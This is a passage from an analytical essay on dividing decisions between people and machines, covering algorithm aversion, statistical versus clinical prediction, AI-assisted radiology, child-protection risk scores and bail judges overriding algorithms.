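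Controllers have also turned down advice designed to match their own way of solving problems. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying...* (2015) asks whether they were rejecting the machine or would have rejected advice from anyone. It also notes that a controller's judgments can vary with tiredness and mood. A simpler explanation, then, is that they may have disagreed with a solution they would have chosen on another day.

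### Choosing between a formula and oneself

Psychologists have studied the same reluctance with money at stake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict how well ten students had done at business school. Participants chose whether to base their bonus on their own predictions or on a statistical model's, and the choice applied to all ten students. Before choosing, some participants saw the model's predictions for 15 other students and those students' actual results.

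The model did better than the participants, but those who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat them. Four similar experiments showed the same pattern. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. They compare this to a driver who forgives himself for choosing a slow route but stops trusting a navigation system that does the same.

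People may abandon an observing machine just as readily as an advising one, because they can often see its mistakes immediately. A nurse finds out within seconds that a loose sensor set off the alarm, while a wrong prediction about a patient's recovery may not come to light for weeks. People can correct a machine more easily when its output is easy to check, but they also see how often it is wrong. The experiments involved only forecasts, so they don't show whether people abandon a detector in the same way.

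In one experiment from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people predicted how high school students had ranked on a mathematics test. They knew that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, which is roughly the double bind of Woods's doctor. A second group could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could replace 10 of the model's 20 predictions with their own.

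People who could change the model's predictions were considerably more likely to use it, and they predicted better as a result. In a second experiment, how much they could change the predictions had little effect on whether they used the model. In a third, being able to make changes made people more satisfied and more inclined to believe that the model was better than they were.

Woods was apparently right that people dislike having to accept or reject a machine's answer without being able to change it. But these results also suggest that a machine could still give advice if people can adjust it. A monitor could recommend a dose of noradrenaline and let the doctor alter it. She might find that as acceptable as a monitor that reported only the blood pressure, and it would save her time. The comparison is limited because the participants risked only a few dollars and nobody would hold them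 responsible for a death. It is also slightly worrying that so little control satisfied them, because a hospital could satisfy its doctors with control that hardly affects the treatment.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment, and point out that many already rely on it to choose films, routes and even partners. The other experiments are partly consistent with this, since most participants also chose the model when they had no information about how it had performed. They turned away from it after seeing it make mistakes, and anyone who works with a machine every day will see it make some.

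Experts may be the hardest people to persuade to take a machine's advice. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a formula and did worse because of it. In a later survey of 183 clinical psychologists, only 31 per cent used algorithms to make predictions about patients. An observing machine would probably suit experts better, since it leaves the prediction to them. But if a formula predicts better than they do, their patients would be worse off with the observing machine. Letting experts adjust the formula's answer carries some of the same risk, because people who adjust an algorithm's forecasts often make them less accurate.

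## The opposite division: people observe and a formula judges

Experts' reluctance to follow formulas does the most harm where the formulas predict better than the experts do, and psychologists have found many such cases. *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the American psychologist Paul Meehl, compared clinicians' judgments about people with the predictions of formulas, which combined the same information according to how earlier cases had turned out. The formulas almost never did worse. If Meehl was right, it is a mistake to have the machine only observe, because the person is then left to combine the information, which a formula could do better.

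### Formulas against experts

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found, which dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about men eligible for parole in Illinois, such as their age and whether they had ever held a job. He gave each man one point for every favourable fact. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

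Burgess also compared his sum with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. Forecasts that a man would behave were right 86 per cent of the time for the sum, 85 per cent for the first psychiatrist and 80 per cent for the second. For forecasts that a man would reoffend, the figures were 51, 30 and 51 per cent. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", whereas the sum gave a forecast for everyone.

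Later reviews found much the same. In 2000, Grove and colleagues examined 136 comparisons between formulas and experts. The formula was clearly more accurate in 46 per cent of them, the expert in fewer than 6 per cent, and the rest were close. When the two are about equally accurate, the formula is still the better choice if it costs less than the expert's time.

Formulas that predicted better than people could still predict poorly. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania. The interviewers' ratings had a correlation of at most 0.06 with how the released prisoners behaved, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula using three facts from the prisoners' records reached 0.22, which still left about 95 per cent of the variation unexplained.

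Meehl insisted that expert and formula should have the same data. Dawes and colleagues found that formulas consistently did better than experts when this was so, and that in the few exceptions, mostly in medicine, the two had different data. In one exception, an intensive-care doctor predicted patients' outcomes better than a standard severity score. But the doctor had examined the patients, so the advantage may have come from observing more rather than from better judgment. A later version of the score did better than doctors' judgment.

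### Good observers, poor judges

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argues that people are good at choosing what to look at and at coding it (turning what they see into an entry such as a number), but bad at combining the entries into a conclusion. On this view, the person should observe and the machine should judge.

His best evidence is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn. Pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then fatal. They rated nine features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The severity ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, and some of the correlations ran in the wrong direction. A formula using the same doctors' feature ratings predicted survival modestly but significantly, which showed that the doctors had recorded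 useful information but lost it when they combined it into an overall rating.

The comparison somewhat favours the formula, because Einhorn fitted it to survival times, while the doctors rated severity. But *Making decisions from an interview* reports a similar result for interviewers. A formula that combined their ratings of separate qualities predicted better than their overall judgments.

In his own example, Dawes tried to predict how the faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students in psychology. He used each student's test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college.

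| Method of prediction | Correlation with later faculty ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee's rating | 0.19 |
| Formula with fitted weights, tested on new students | 0.38 |
| Formula with random weights, on average | 0.39 |
| Formula with equal weights | 0.48 |
| Best possible weights, found with hindsight | 0.54 |

The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the students, because the committee changed its rating scale from year to year. With so few students, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.24 and 0.56, so these data alone can't show that the committee did worse than equal weights. The committee had also admitted all of these students, so its ratings of them probably varied little, which lowers the correlation.

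Other studies had similar results, though. In one, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, and on average they classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly. The ratio of each firm's assets to its liabilities classified 80 per cent correctly, and only nine of the officers did better.

### Why equal weights work

It seems odd that a formula giving every fact the same weight should beat one with carefully fitted weights. Equal weighting first requires putting the measures on a common scale, or a test scored in hundreds would swamp grades that run from 0 to 4. If there are M measures, their sum has this correlation with the outcome:

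M × a / √(M + M(M − 1) × b)

Here a is the measures' average correlation with the outcome, and b is their average correlation with one another. If three measures each correlate 0.30 with later success and not at all with one another, their sum correlates 0.52 with success. If they also correlate 0.50 with one another, their sum correlates 0.37 with success. Either way, the sum predicts better than any single measure, because a student's bad luck on the test has little to do with her luck in her grades.

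Changing the weights usually makes little difference to the ranking. If two measures are unrelated, a formula that counts the first twice and one that counts the second twice still produce results with a correlation of 0.80. Fitted weights also partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes estimates that a designer needs 15 or 20 cases for each measure before fitted weights do better than equal ones on new cases.

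The expert still has to choose the measures and know whether a higher value of each one raises or lowers the prediction. The random weights in the table worked because Dawes had given each one the correct sign. Adding the measures together also works best when each one shifts the prediction in the same direction regardless of the others. For example, a normal pulse is usually evidence against internal bleeding, but it is much weaker evidence in a patient taking a drug that slows the heart.

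The same method can separate facts from values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Both sides had ballistics experts arguing for particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked policymakers what mattered to them, and had the experts rate each bullet on stopping an attacker, seriously injuring him and endangering bystanders. A formula combined the ratings, using weights that were the policymakers' responsibility. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so the researchers made them equal. The winning bullet stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to injure people, and all sides accepted it.

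### Pathfinder

Pathfinder, a program that researchers in California began building in 1983, applied this division to diagnosing lymph node diseases. A pathologist examined the tissue under a microscope and reported its features. The program calculated the probability of each of more than 60 diseases, then suggested which feature to look for next to narrow the list.

Pathfinder's probabilities came from one expert, Bharat Nathwani, rather than from counts of past cases like those Burgess used. Nathwani estimated 13,736 of them himself, and the software derived the rest. Pathfinder therefore combined his knowledge more systematically than he could in his head, but his mistakes could also carry over into its results.

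Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, tested two versions of Pathfinder on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred. The simpler version treated the features as independent once the disease was known, so it could count related features twice. The other version accounted for the relations between features. A pathologist who did not specialise in lymph nodes entered the features, and Nathwani made his own diagnosis from her list. The simpler version's top diagnosis agreed with his in 47 cases, and the other version's agreed in 50.

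The test measured how closely the program agreed with Nathwani, who could be wrong, so it could not have shown the program outperforming him. The researchers did not use the patients' true diseases as the standard because of problems with how people reported features. Non-specialists missed or misread so many features that their errors hid the difference between the two versions. Experts usually recognised the disease at once and, when asked for features, mostly reported those that confirmed it.

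This is a problem for Dawes's division, which requires people to observe well without judging first. If an expert reports only what fits her diagnosis, the program will tend to return that diagnosis with a probability attached. Nor can a formula correct the entry when a beginner misreads the slide. In this work, a machine that found the features reliably might have helped more than one that combined them. Pathfinder also made the pathologist the link between the program and the patient, an arrangement Woods had objected to in medical expert systems.

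### Conditions for handing over the judgment

Meehl's argument requires a measurable outcome, inputs that people have coded in advance, and a stable relation between the two. Recht argues that when these conditions hold, formulas predict better than people almost by definition, because the comparison is based on the average success of their predictions.

His proof can use the Brier score, on which lower is better. Suppose a share q of patients with identical records die, and a forecaster gives each of them a probability p of dying. The average score is then:

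q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is lowest when p equals q, so the best forecast is the death rate among patients with that record. If 30 per cent die, forecasting 30 per cent for everyone scores 0.21. A doctor who picks half of them on a hunch with no predictive value, and forecasts 60 per cent for those and zero for the others, scores 0.30. If her hunch were right and the two halves died at those rates, she would score 0.12 and beat the formula. To do so, she would need to know something the record leaves out, such as the broken leg that keeps Meehl's regular filmgoer at home.

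The proof concerns the best possible formula. A real one has to estimate q from past cases, and may do it badly if there are few cases or many missing entries. The death rate can also change. Once doctors could treat Hodgkin's disease, a formula fitted to Einhorn's patients would have become useless for predicting survival. Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they become ineffective within years. Dawes and colleagues argue, however, that people can update a formula from new results, whereas many clinicians never find out how their patients fared.

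Few decisions meet all three conditions completely.

| Decision | Measurable outcome | Inputs coded in advance | Stable relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this firm go bankrupt? | Yes | Yes, from its accounts | Until the economy changes |
| Will this prisoner reoffend if released? | Partly, as most offences go unrecorded | Yes | Until laws or policing change |
| Which treatment suits this complex sepsis patient? | Partly, as nobody sees the result of the treatment not given | Mostly | Uncertain for rare combinations of problems |
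| Is this approaching aircraft hostile? | Sometimes, but there are few cases | Partly | No, as an enemy can change tactics |
| Did this offside player interfere with play? | No, only officials' opinions | Partly | Until the lawmakers change the rule |

Acting on a prediction can also make its accuracy hard to measure. If staff on a psychiatric ward expect a patient to become violent and take precautions, and he stays calm, they may have been wrong or they may have prevented the violence. Similarly, a bank that refuses a loan cannot see whether the applicant would have repaid it.

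### Machines that can do both

Dawes left the observing to people because, in 1979, there were few alternatives to an expert's observations. Machines can now both read scans and interviews and combine the results. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), the language model GPT-5 estimated the severity of post-traumatic stress from what people said in interviews. It did better than a smaller model trained for the task, although the smaller model still added useful information.

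A machine that reads text well isn't necessarily the best at combining the information into a judgment. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) gave four small language models of the time survey answers from people in 64 countries and asked how satisfied each person was with life. Ordinary regression, a standard way of fitting weights, made smaller errors than any of the models. Today's models may well do better, but a hospital could also use a language model to code the doctors' notes and a fitted formula to combine the entries.

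If the machine can do both steps, adding a person helps only if the result is better than the machine's alone, and often it isn't. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to gather 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. But only 171 of the comparisons also included the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

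Whether combining a person with an AI improves results depends on which performs better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Combinations beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, but fell short by 0.54 when the AI was. A person who is less accurate than the machine will often replace its right answers with wrong ones. Dawes and colleagues reported the same pattern decades earlier, in the few studies where clinicians could revise a formula's answer.

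Medical studies have found similar but less certain results. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not make doctors' diagnoses more accurate, although the model alone did better than the doctors. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that doctors with a model did not always outperform the model alone. They found only ten eligible studies and call the evidence highly uncertain. An analysis of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues, quoted in HIFA's *Generative AI and the clinical encounter*, concludes that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the two together rarely achieve full complementarity, which means outperforming both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

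These studies mostly measure success on a set task. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that few measured patient outcomes. Many also tested models weaker than those now available, so the machine's advantage on such tasks has probably grown.

A weaker partner can still help if it makes different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several people and several AI systems gave the most accurate diagnoses, because people often got right the cases that the AI got wrong, and vice versa. ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses* reports that the study used over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 cases. The study tested how well people and machines judge, but not how well they observe, because all the cases were written descriptions, for which somebody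 had already examined the patient and decided what to write down.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This favours dividing the work but doesn't show who should do which part. The analysis was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways too.

### Choosing which step to automate

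A designer can decide which step to automate by measuring where the person does worse than the available machine, provided that somebody can score the outcome. A hospital, for example, would record what its doctors observed, what they concluded and what happened to the patients. It could then fit a formula that predicts outcomes from the doctors' observations and test it on new patients, as Einhorn did. If the formula is more accurate than the doctors' own conclusions, judging is the weak step. To test the observing, the hospital would compare the doctors' findings with the machine's in cases that a biopsy or later events had settled.

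Which step to automate will differ from one job to another. Einhorn's pathologists made observations good enough to predict survival but needed help judging them. The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial probably needed help finding growths. On a surgical ward at night, a monitor may be better than a nurse at noticing a fall in blood pressure and better than a doctor at estimating the chance of a bleed. The rule would then automate both steps, though someone would still have to decide how much worse it is to miss a bleed than to do a needless scan.

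Without a later outcome to check judgments against, nobody can tell whether a formula judges better than a person or is only more consistent. For example, a formula for deciding whether an offside player interfered with play could be fitted only to past referees' decisions. It might apply their opinions more consistently than they did, but no later event would show that it was right.

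## Context that the machine does not record

Even Meehl accepted that a person should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula uses a man's age, his habits and the day of the week to give a 90 per cent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then a friend learns that the man broke his leg this morning. The formula may be very good on ordinary evenings, but it doesn't account for a broken leg, so the friend can now predict better than it does.

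Doctors, judges and social workers often know facts about a case that bear on the decision but are not in the machine's input. If they interpret the machine's observations themselves, they can take these facts into account. How well this works depends on which facts are missing from the input.

### Facts, purposes and looking in the wrong place

Often the missing context is a fact that somebody could have recorded for the machine but didn't. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chest X-ray with a cloudy patch that could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pneumonia and the absence of one makes cancer more likely, but the X-ray doesn't show whether the patient has a cough.

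Suppose that of 100 patients with such a patch, 80 have pneumonia and 20 have cancer, and that 90 per cent of the pneumonia patients have a cough but only 45 per cent of the cancer patients do. Of the 19 patients without a cough, 8 have pneumonia and 11 have cancer, so learning that a patient has no cough raises the chance of cancer from 20 to 58 per cent. The machine's report of a patch four centimetres across is still true, and the doctor can take the lack of a cough into account when she interprets it. She could also correct a machine that diagnosed pneumonia, but she would first need to know whether its diagnosis had already done so.

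A decision can also depend on purposes, which are not facts about the case. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang note in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) that American judges may pursue several aims at once in sentencing. Suppose a prediction formula gives two men awaiting sentence the same 30 per cent chance of reoffending, but one stole food and the other broke a stranger's jaw. A judge who thinks that punishment should reflect the harm done can give the second man a longer sentence without disputing either prediction. The prediction formula could include the broken jaw, but it could not determine how much the injury ought to count. In the threshold formula, the judge changes the costs and keeps the probability the same.

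In both examples, the person can supply the missing context after the machine has finished, which is when the principle gives her the case. But some facts change what should have been observed in the first place. After abdominal surgery, many patients get pain relief through an epidural, a fine tube placed near the spinal cord. Very occasionally, blood collects around the tube and presses on the cord, especially in patients taking blood thinners. Unless surgeons relieve the pressure within hours, the patient may never walk again. Yet the amount of blood is small, so the patient's blood pressure and pulse can stay normal all night.

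A bedside monitor would report those two figures accurately, but even the most skilful interpretation of them would not reveal the danger. Somebody has to know about the epidural and the blood thinner, realise what they could lead to, and ask the patient to move her legs. A division of work in which the machine observes first fails here, because the doctor has to interpret the situation before she knows what to look for, and she can rescue the patient only by making that observation herself.

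Hospitals can have nurses check leg strength at set times because doctors already know about this complication. It is harder to prepare for a danger that nobody has thought of. Singh and colleagues built an assistant for security analysts that learns from past investigations what to show. It depends on the assumption that the possible types of context are finite and known. If an intruder obtained a password by telephoning the help desk, the key evidence would be in the phone call, and no selection of network measurements would include it.

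### Radiologists and the patient's history

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much missing facts matter in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospital system. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. The researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists who assessed the same patients as the standard.

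Seeing the patients' histories brought the radiologists' probabilities 4 per cent closer to the specialists' verdict on average, a small but statistically significant gain. The gain did not appear to depend on whether the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, so people can apparently add missing facts to what a machine supplies. But the specialists had read the histories too, so part of the gain may only reflect both groups drawing the same conclusions from the same notes, whether or not those conclusions were right.

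The AI's probabilities did not significantly improve the radiologists' average performance, although the AI by itself was more accurate than 78 per cent of them. They didn't ignore it, since their own probabilities moved towards the AI's. Seeing its output helped when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong and hurt when the AI was unsure. The researchers explain this with a model of how a radiologist combines the two sources:

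final log odds = 0.88 × log odds from her own reading + 0.26 × log likelihood ratio of the AI's output

Correct updating would give both terms a weight of 1 and would count only what the AI's output added to her own evidence. Suppose she thinks a finding is 50 per cent likely, and the AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the output is independent of her evidence, she should raise her estimate to 90 per cent. With a weight of 0.26, she raises it only to 64 per cent. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on AI recommendations, also finds that people give them too little weight.

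If a radiologist gives the AI too little weight, she wastes some of its evidence, but that alone would not make her worse than she was without it. The harm comes from a second mistake, treating the AI's evidence as separate from her own when both come from the same image. When the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists who saw it raised their own estimates on average, although correct updating would have lowered them.

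The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its output and the radiologists' judgment would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of them, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. But they combined the evidence badly, and Agarwal and colleagues therefore conclude that a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's probabilities. This weakens the case for relying on people to add context to a machine's numbers, even if the context is real.

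### Child-protection hotlines

American child-protection agencies receive about four million calls a year, and their staff often have only minutes to decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a tool that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20 based on government records. For families with the highest scores, staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

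For part of this time, a technical fault gave the tool wrong inputs, often zeros, so some families received the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to examine whether staff followed mistaken scores. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff sent almost 60 per cent of cases for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30 per cent otherwise. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, and for 15 per cent of the others.

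Staff were less consistent at spotting scores that were too high. When the display called for an investigation unless a supervisor agreed otherwise, they investigated 66 per cent of the time. This fell only to 57 per cent when the correct score would not have triggered the rule.

This is encouraging evidence that people can catch a machine's errors, but weaker evidence that they do so by using context the machine does not record. Staff could still look up the correct information in the families' records, so they may have caught the errors by reading what the tool should have read. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and people who learn the job with a score on the screen might not do as well.

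In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed 13 of the county's staff to find out what they knew that was missing from the tool's data. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the records included the child's father, but the staff member knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, separated parents kept reporting each other during a dispute. Every report could raise the score, though staff who had spoken to the people involved thought the children were in no danger.

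In another case the score was low, but the caller described worrying details about a relative who was visiting the family. The tool left him out because the records did not show that he was there. This resembles the epidural case, since the score was based on the wrong people. Staff caught the problem because they were talking to the caller. Someone who saw only the tool's output would have had no reason to ask who was staying in the house.

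Kawakami and colleagues did not check whether these decisions turned out well, and staff may remember their successes better than their mistakes. Most staff also knew little about how the tool worked, because the county had deliberately told them little, fearing they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. But a person who doesn't know what a score already includes can't tell whether she is adding a fact or counting it twice. One staff member suggested a good remedy, which was to let staff remove an item, such as the jailed father, and see how the score changed.

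Grimon and Mills (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Better Together?* because they measured what happened to the children. In a randomised trial with 4,681 cases, teams of about five social workers discussed each report. For some families, they could also consult a score for the risk that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. The teams used the score in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 21 per cent lower in the group with the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

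The teams with the score did not simply follow it, since they investigated no more of the high-scoring children than teams without it did. According to their notes, they talked more about things the score left out, such as who was in the family and what had recently changed. The score summarised the family's history, which may have freed them to think about the current report. Grimon and Mills also suggest that the teams considered whether an investigation would help, which is a different question from whether a child will be removed.

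The researchers could not let the algorithm decide alone, for legal and practical reasons, so they estimated how it would have performed. They concluded that the teams with the score probably did better than the score alone would have. The trial supports leaving the final decision to people who have context. But the score the teams saw was a prediction, not an observation, so the trial gives no reason to withhold the machine's interpretation from such people.

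*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports another randomised trial, which followed 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score arranged foster care or services for more of the highest-risk children. Little changed for the other children, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Here the benefit apparently came from acting on high scores.

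### Seeing too many broken legs

A broken leg is an unusually good reason to overrule a formula, because anyone can check it and it makes it almost certain that the man will not go out. Most things people notice about a case are much weaker reasons. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), an account by the university research group GroupLens, reports that Allegheny's staff reduced the racial disparities in the tool's scores. But it also quotes a worker who thought that a prison term ten years ago had nothing to do with the present. That may be true of a parent who has since changed completely. Whether old convictions matter in general is a statistical question, and a formula fitted to thousands of families is a better guide to it than a worker's judgment.

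A person who overrides a formula for false exceptions can quickly cancel the benefit of catching real ones. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 800 of 1,000 cases, and its 200 errors include 20 real exceptions that a person can recognise. If she also overrides 80 ordinary cases on hunches with no predictive value, she will replace about 65 right answers with wrong ones and correct about 15 errors.

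| Cases the person overrides | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 800 |
| The 20 real broken legs | 820 |
| The 20 real ones and 80 ordinary cases | about 770 |

Even though she recognises every broken leg, she outperforms the formula only if she overrides it in fewer than about 32 ordinary cases. The better the formula is, the fewer such mistakes she can make and still outperform it.

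Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States, and these judges mostly failed this test. Before trial, a judge decides whether to release a defendant, who might then miss a court date or commit another crime. The judges saw an algorithm's risk scores and recommendation, along with details it did not use, such as a full description of the charges. They could override the recommendation and often did.

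A judge who prefers to release more people will see more misconduct even if her predictions are excellent. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released far more people than others, so the researchers could use the lenient judges' results to estimate how the defendants whom stricter judges detained would have behaved.

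Overall, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides no better than random.

These failures are unlikely to result from judges pursuing other goals. Unlike a sentencing judge, a bail judge in this city is allowed to consider only the risk of misconduct. Some judges may have cared about other things anyway, or feared new crimes more than missed court dates, but the results were similar when the researchers examined types of misconduct and groups of defendants separately.

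The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, so a court can't identify the better ones by counting overrides. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an address in another state. After hearing a case in which somebody on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

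Outside pressure does not seem to correct this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual behavior soon after the election.

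Evidence from medicine is harder to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of its positive findings at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. Sometimes they diagnosed a clot that the software had not found. When these patients had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the software agreed in 54 per cent of cases that there was no clot. Many of these diagnoses may have been false alarms, but treatment could also have dissolved some of the clots before the second scan.

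The child-protection teams may have done better than the bail judges because they had a caller's fresh account of the family and had to defend their views to colleagues. The choice of outcome may also have mattered. The bail algorithm predicted misconduct, which was also the study's measure of success. The child-protection algorithm predicted removal from home, but the researchers counted injuries. People have more room to improve on a formula when it was built to predict something other than the outcome they care about.

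In *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When their decision differed from the score, they justified it partly by arguing that the algorithm relied too much on the past. This is sometimes a good objection, as with the jailed father, but caseworkers could raise it in every case, because any such score relies on the past.

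An agency could also ask a person, before overriding the score, to name a fact that a colleague can check, confirm that the score doesn't already include it, and explain why it should change the answer so much. The agency could then record how her overrides turn out. If most fail, it could let her add facts to the file but leave the calculation to the formula. It should treat overrides based on the purpose of the decision separately, since outcomes can't show that a judge gave too much weight to a broken jaw.

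### Machines that read the notes

The machines in these studies had limited inputs. The radiology AI used an image, the Allegheny tool used entries in government databases, and the bail algorithm added up points for matters such as previous arrests. Some of the context that people supplied was missing only because earlier software couldn't use it. Language models can now process a doctor's notes, an X-ray and a conversation, so a cough that somebody has written down need no longer be something that only the doctor can take into account.

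Researchers already use such models to turn free text into data. Grimon and Mills used one to compare what the teams wrote during their discussions. Agarwal and colleagues used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort 104 radiologists' comments about the AI, and it classed 57 as finding the tool helpful and only two as confused. The study of post-traumatic stress went further, using GPT-5 to draw conclusions about patients from their own words.

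Decision-support systems leave a good deal of text unused. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compared a risk assessment that more than 30 American states had adopted with the notes of the caseworkers who filled it in. The scores did not match what the caseworkers had written about the families. A model given the notes might recover some of the information missing from the form, but it would also take in the caseworkers' prejudices.

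When a person and a machine have the same written file, the person's advantage may disappear, as it did in the trial by Goh and colleagues. But the doctors in that trial had no patient in front of them, so they could not notice anything the file left out.

Privacy is another obstacle. According to Agarwal and colleagues, patients' histories are much harder to assemble for training an AI than images are, because American privacy law requires people to review the text by hand. A general model that reads one patient's notes at the time of use doesn't need such a training set, but the hospital still has to give it access to the notes.

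Giving a model more text to read still leaves some gaps. Nobody may have written down that the father is in jail, and a caller who wants revenge may lie. A model might recognise the signs of a dispute between parents, but so far the evidence that staff do this well comes mainly from their own accounts. More text also doesn't settle what a decision should aim to achieve. A model could read every judgment a court has issued and estimate how much weight its judges usually give to a broken jaw, but that would describe their past choices, not how the next offender ought to be sentenced.

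A model that can hold a conversation might even help with the visiting relative, because it could ask the caller whether anyone else was staying in the house. But it would need some idea of what might be wrong to choose that question. It would be interpreting the case to decide what to observe, as the doctor did when she asked her patient to move her legs. A designer who limited the machine to observing would have to give up this ability.

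A county could find out how much of the gap remains by reviewing old cases. It would give a model the records and the transcript of each call, then count how many of the successful overrides the model would have made by itself. For those the model would have missed, the county would also have to look at what the staff had known.

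## Whether the person stays in charge when the machine chooses what is seen

Allegheny County's hotline staff could catch mistakes in the risk score because they had spoken to the callers themselves. If the county let software take the calls and pass on the relevant facts, the staff would know only what the software passed on. They would still decide which families to investigate, but it is doubtful that they would still be in charge.

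To stay in charge, a person needs to make the final choice, have grounds for disagreeing that don't come from the machine, and have the time and skill to use them. A doctor who may reject anything on the monitor's screen but knows nothing else about the patient is not in charge, because she has no independent grounds for rejecting what it shows.

A machine that only observes leaves the final choice to the doctor by design, but it doesn't give her independent grounds for making it. She has some if she has examined the patient or talked to the nurse, but hardly any if she covers three wards from a desk. Her time and skill depend largely on the hospital. The machine may save her an hour of searching, but the hospital may then give her more patients. If she stops searching for herself, she may also get worse at it, as the Polish colonoscopy doctors perhaps did.

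### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can always overrule her subordinate. But if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, she does better to approve his proposals, which gives him real authority.

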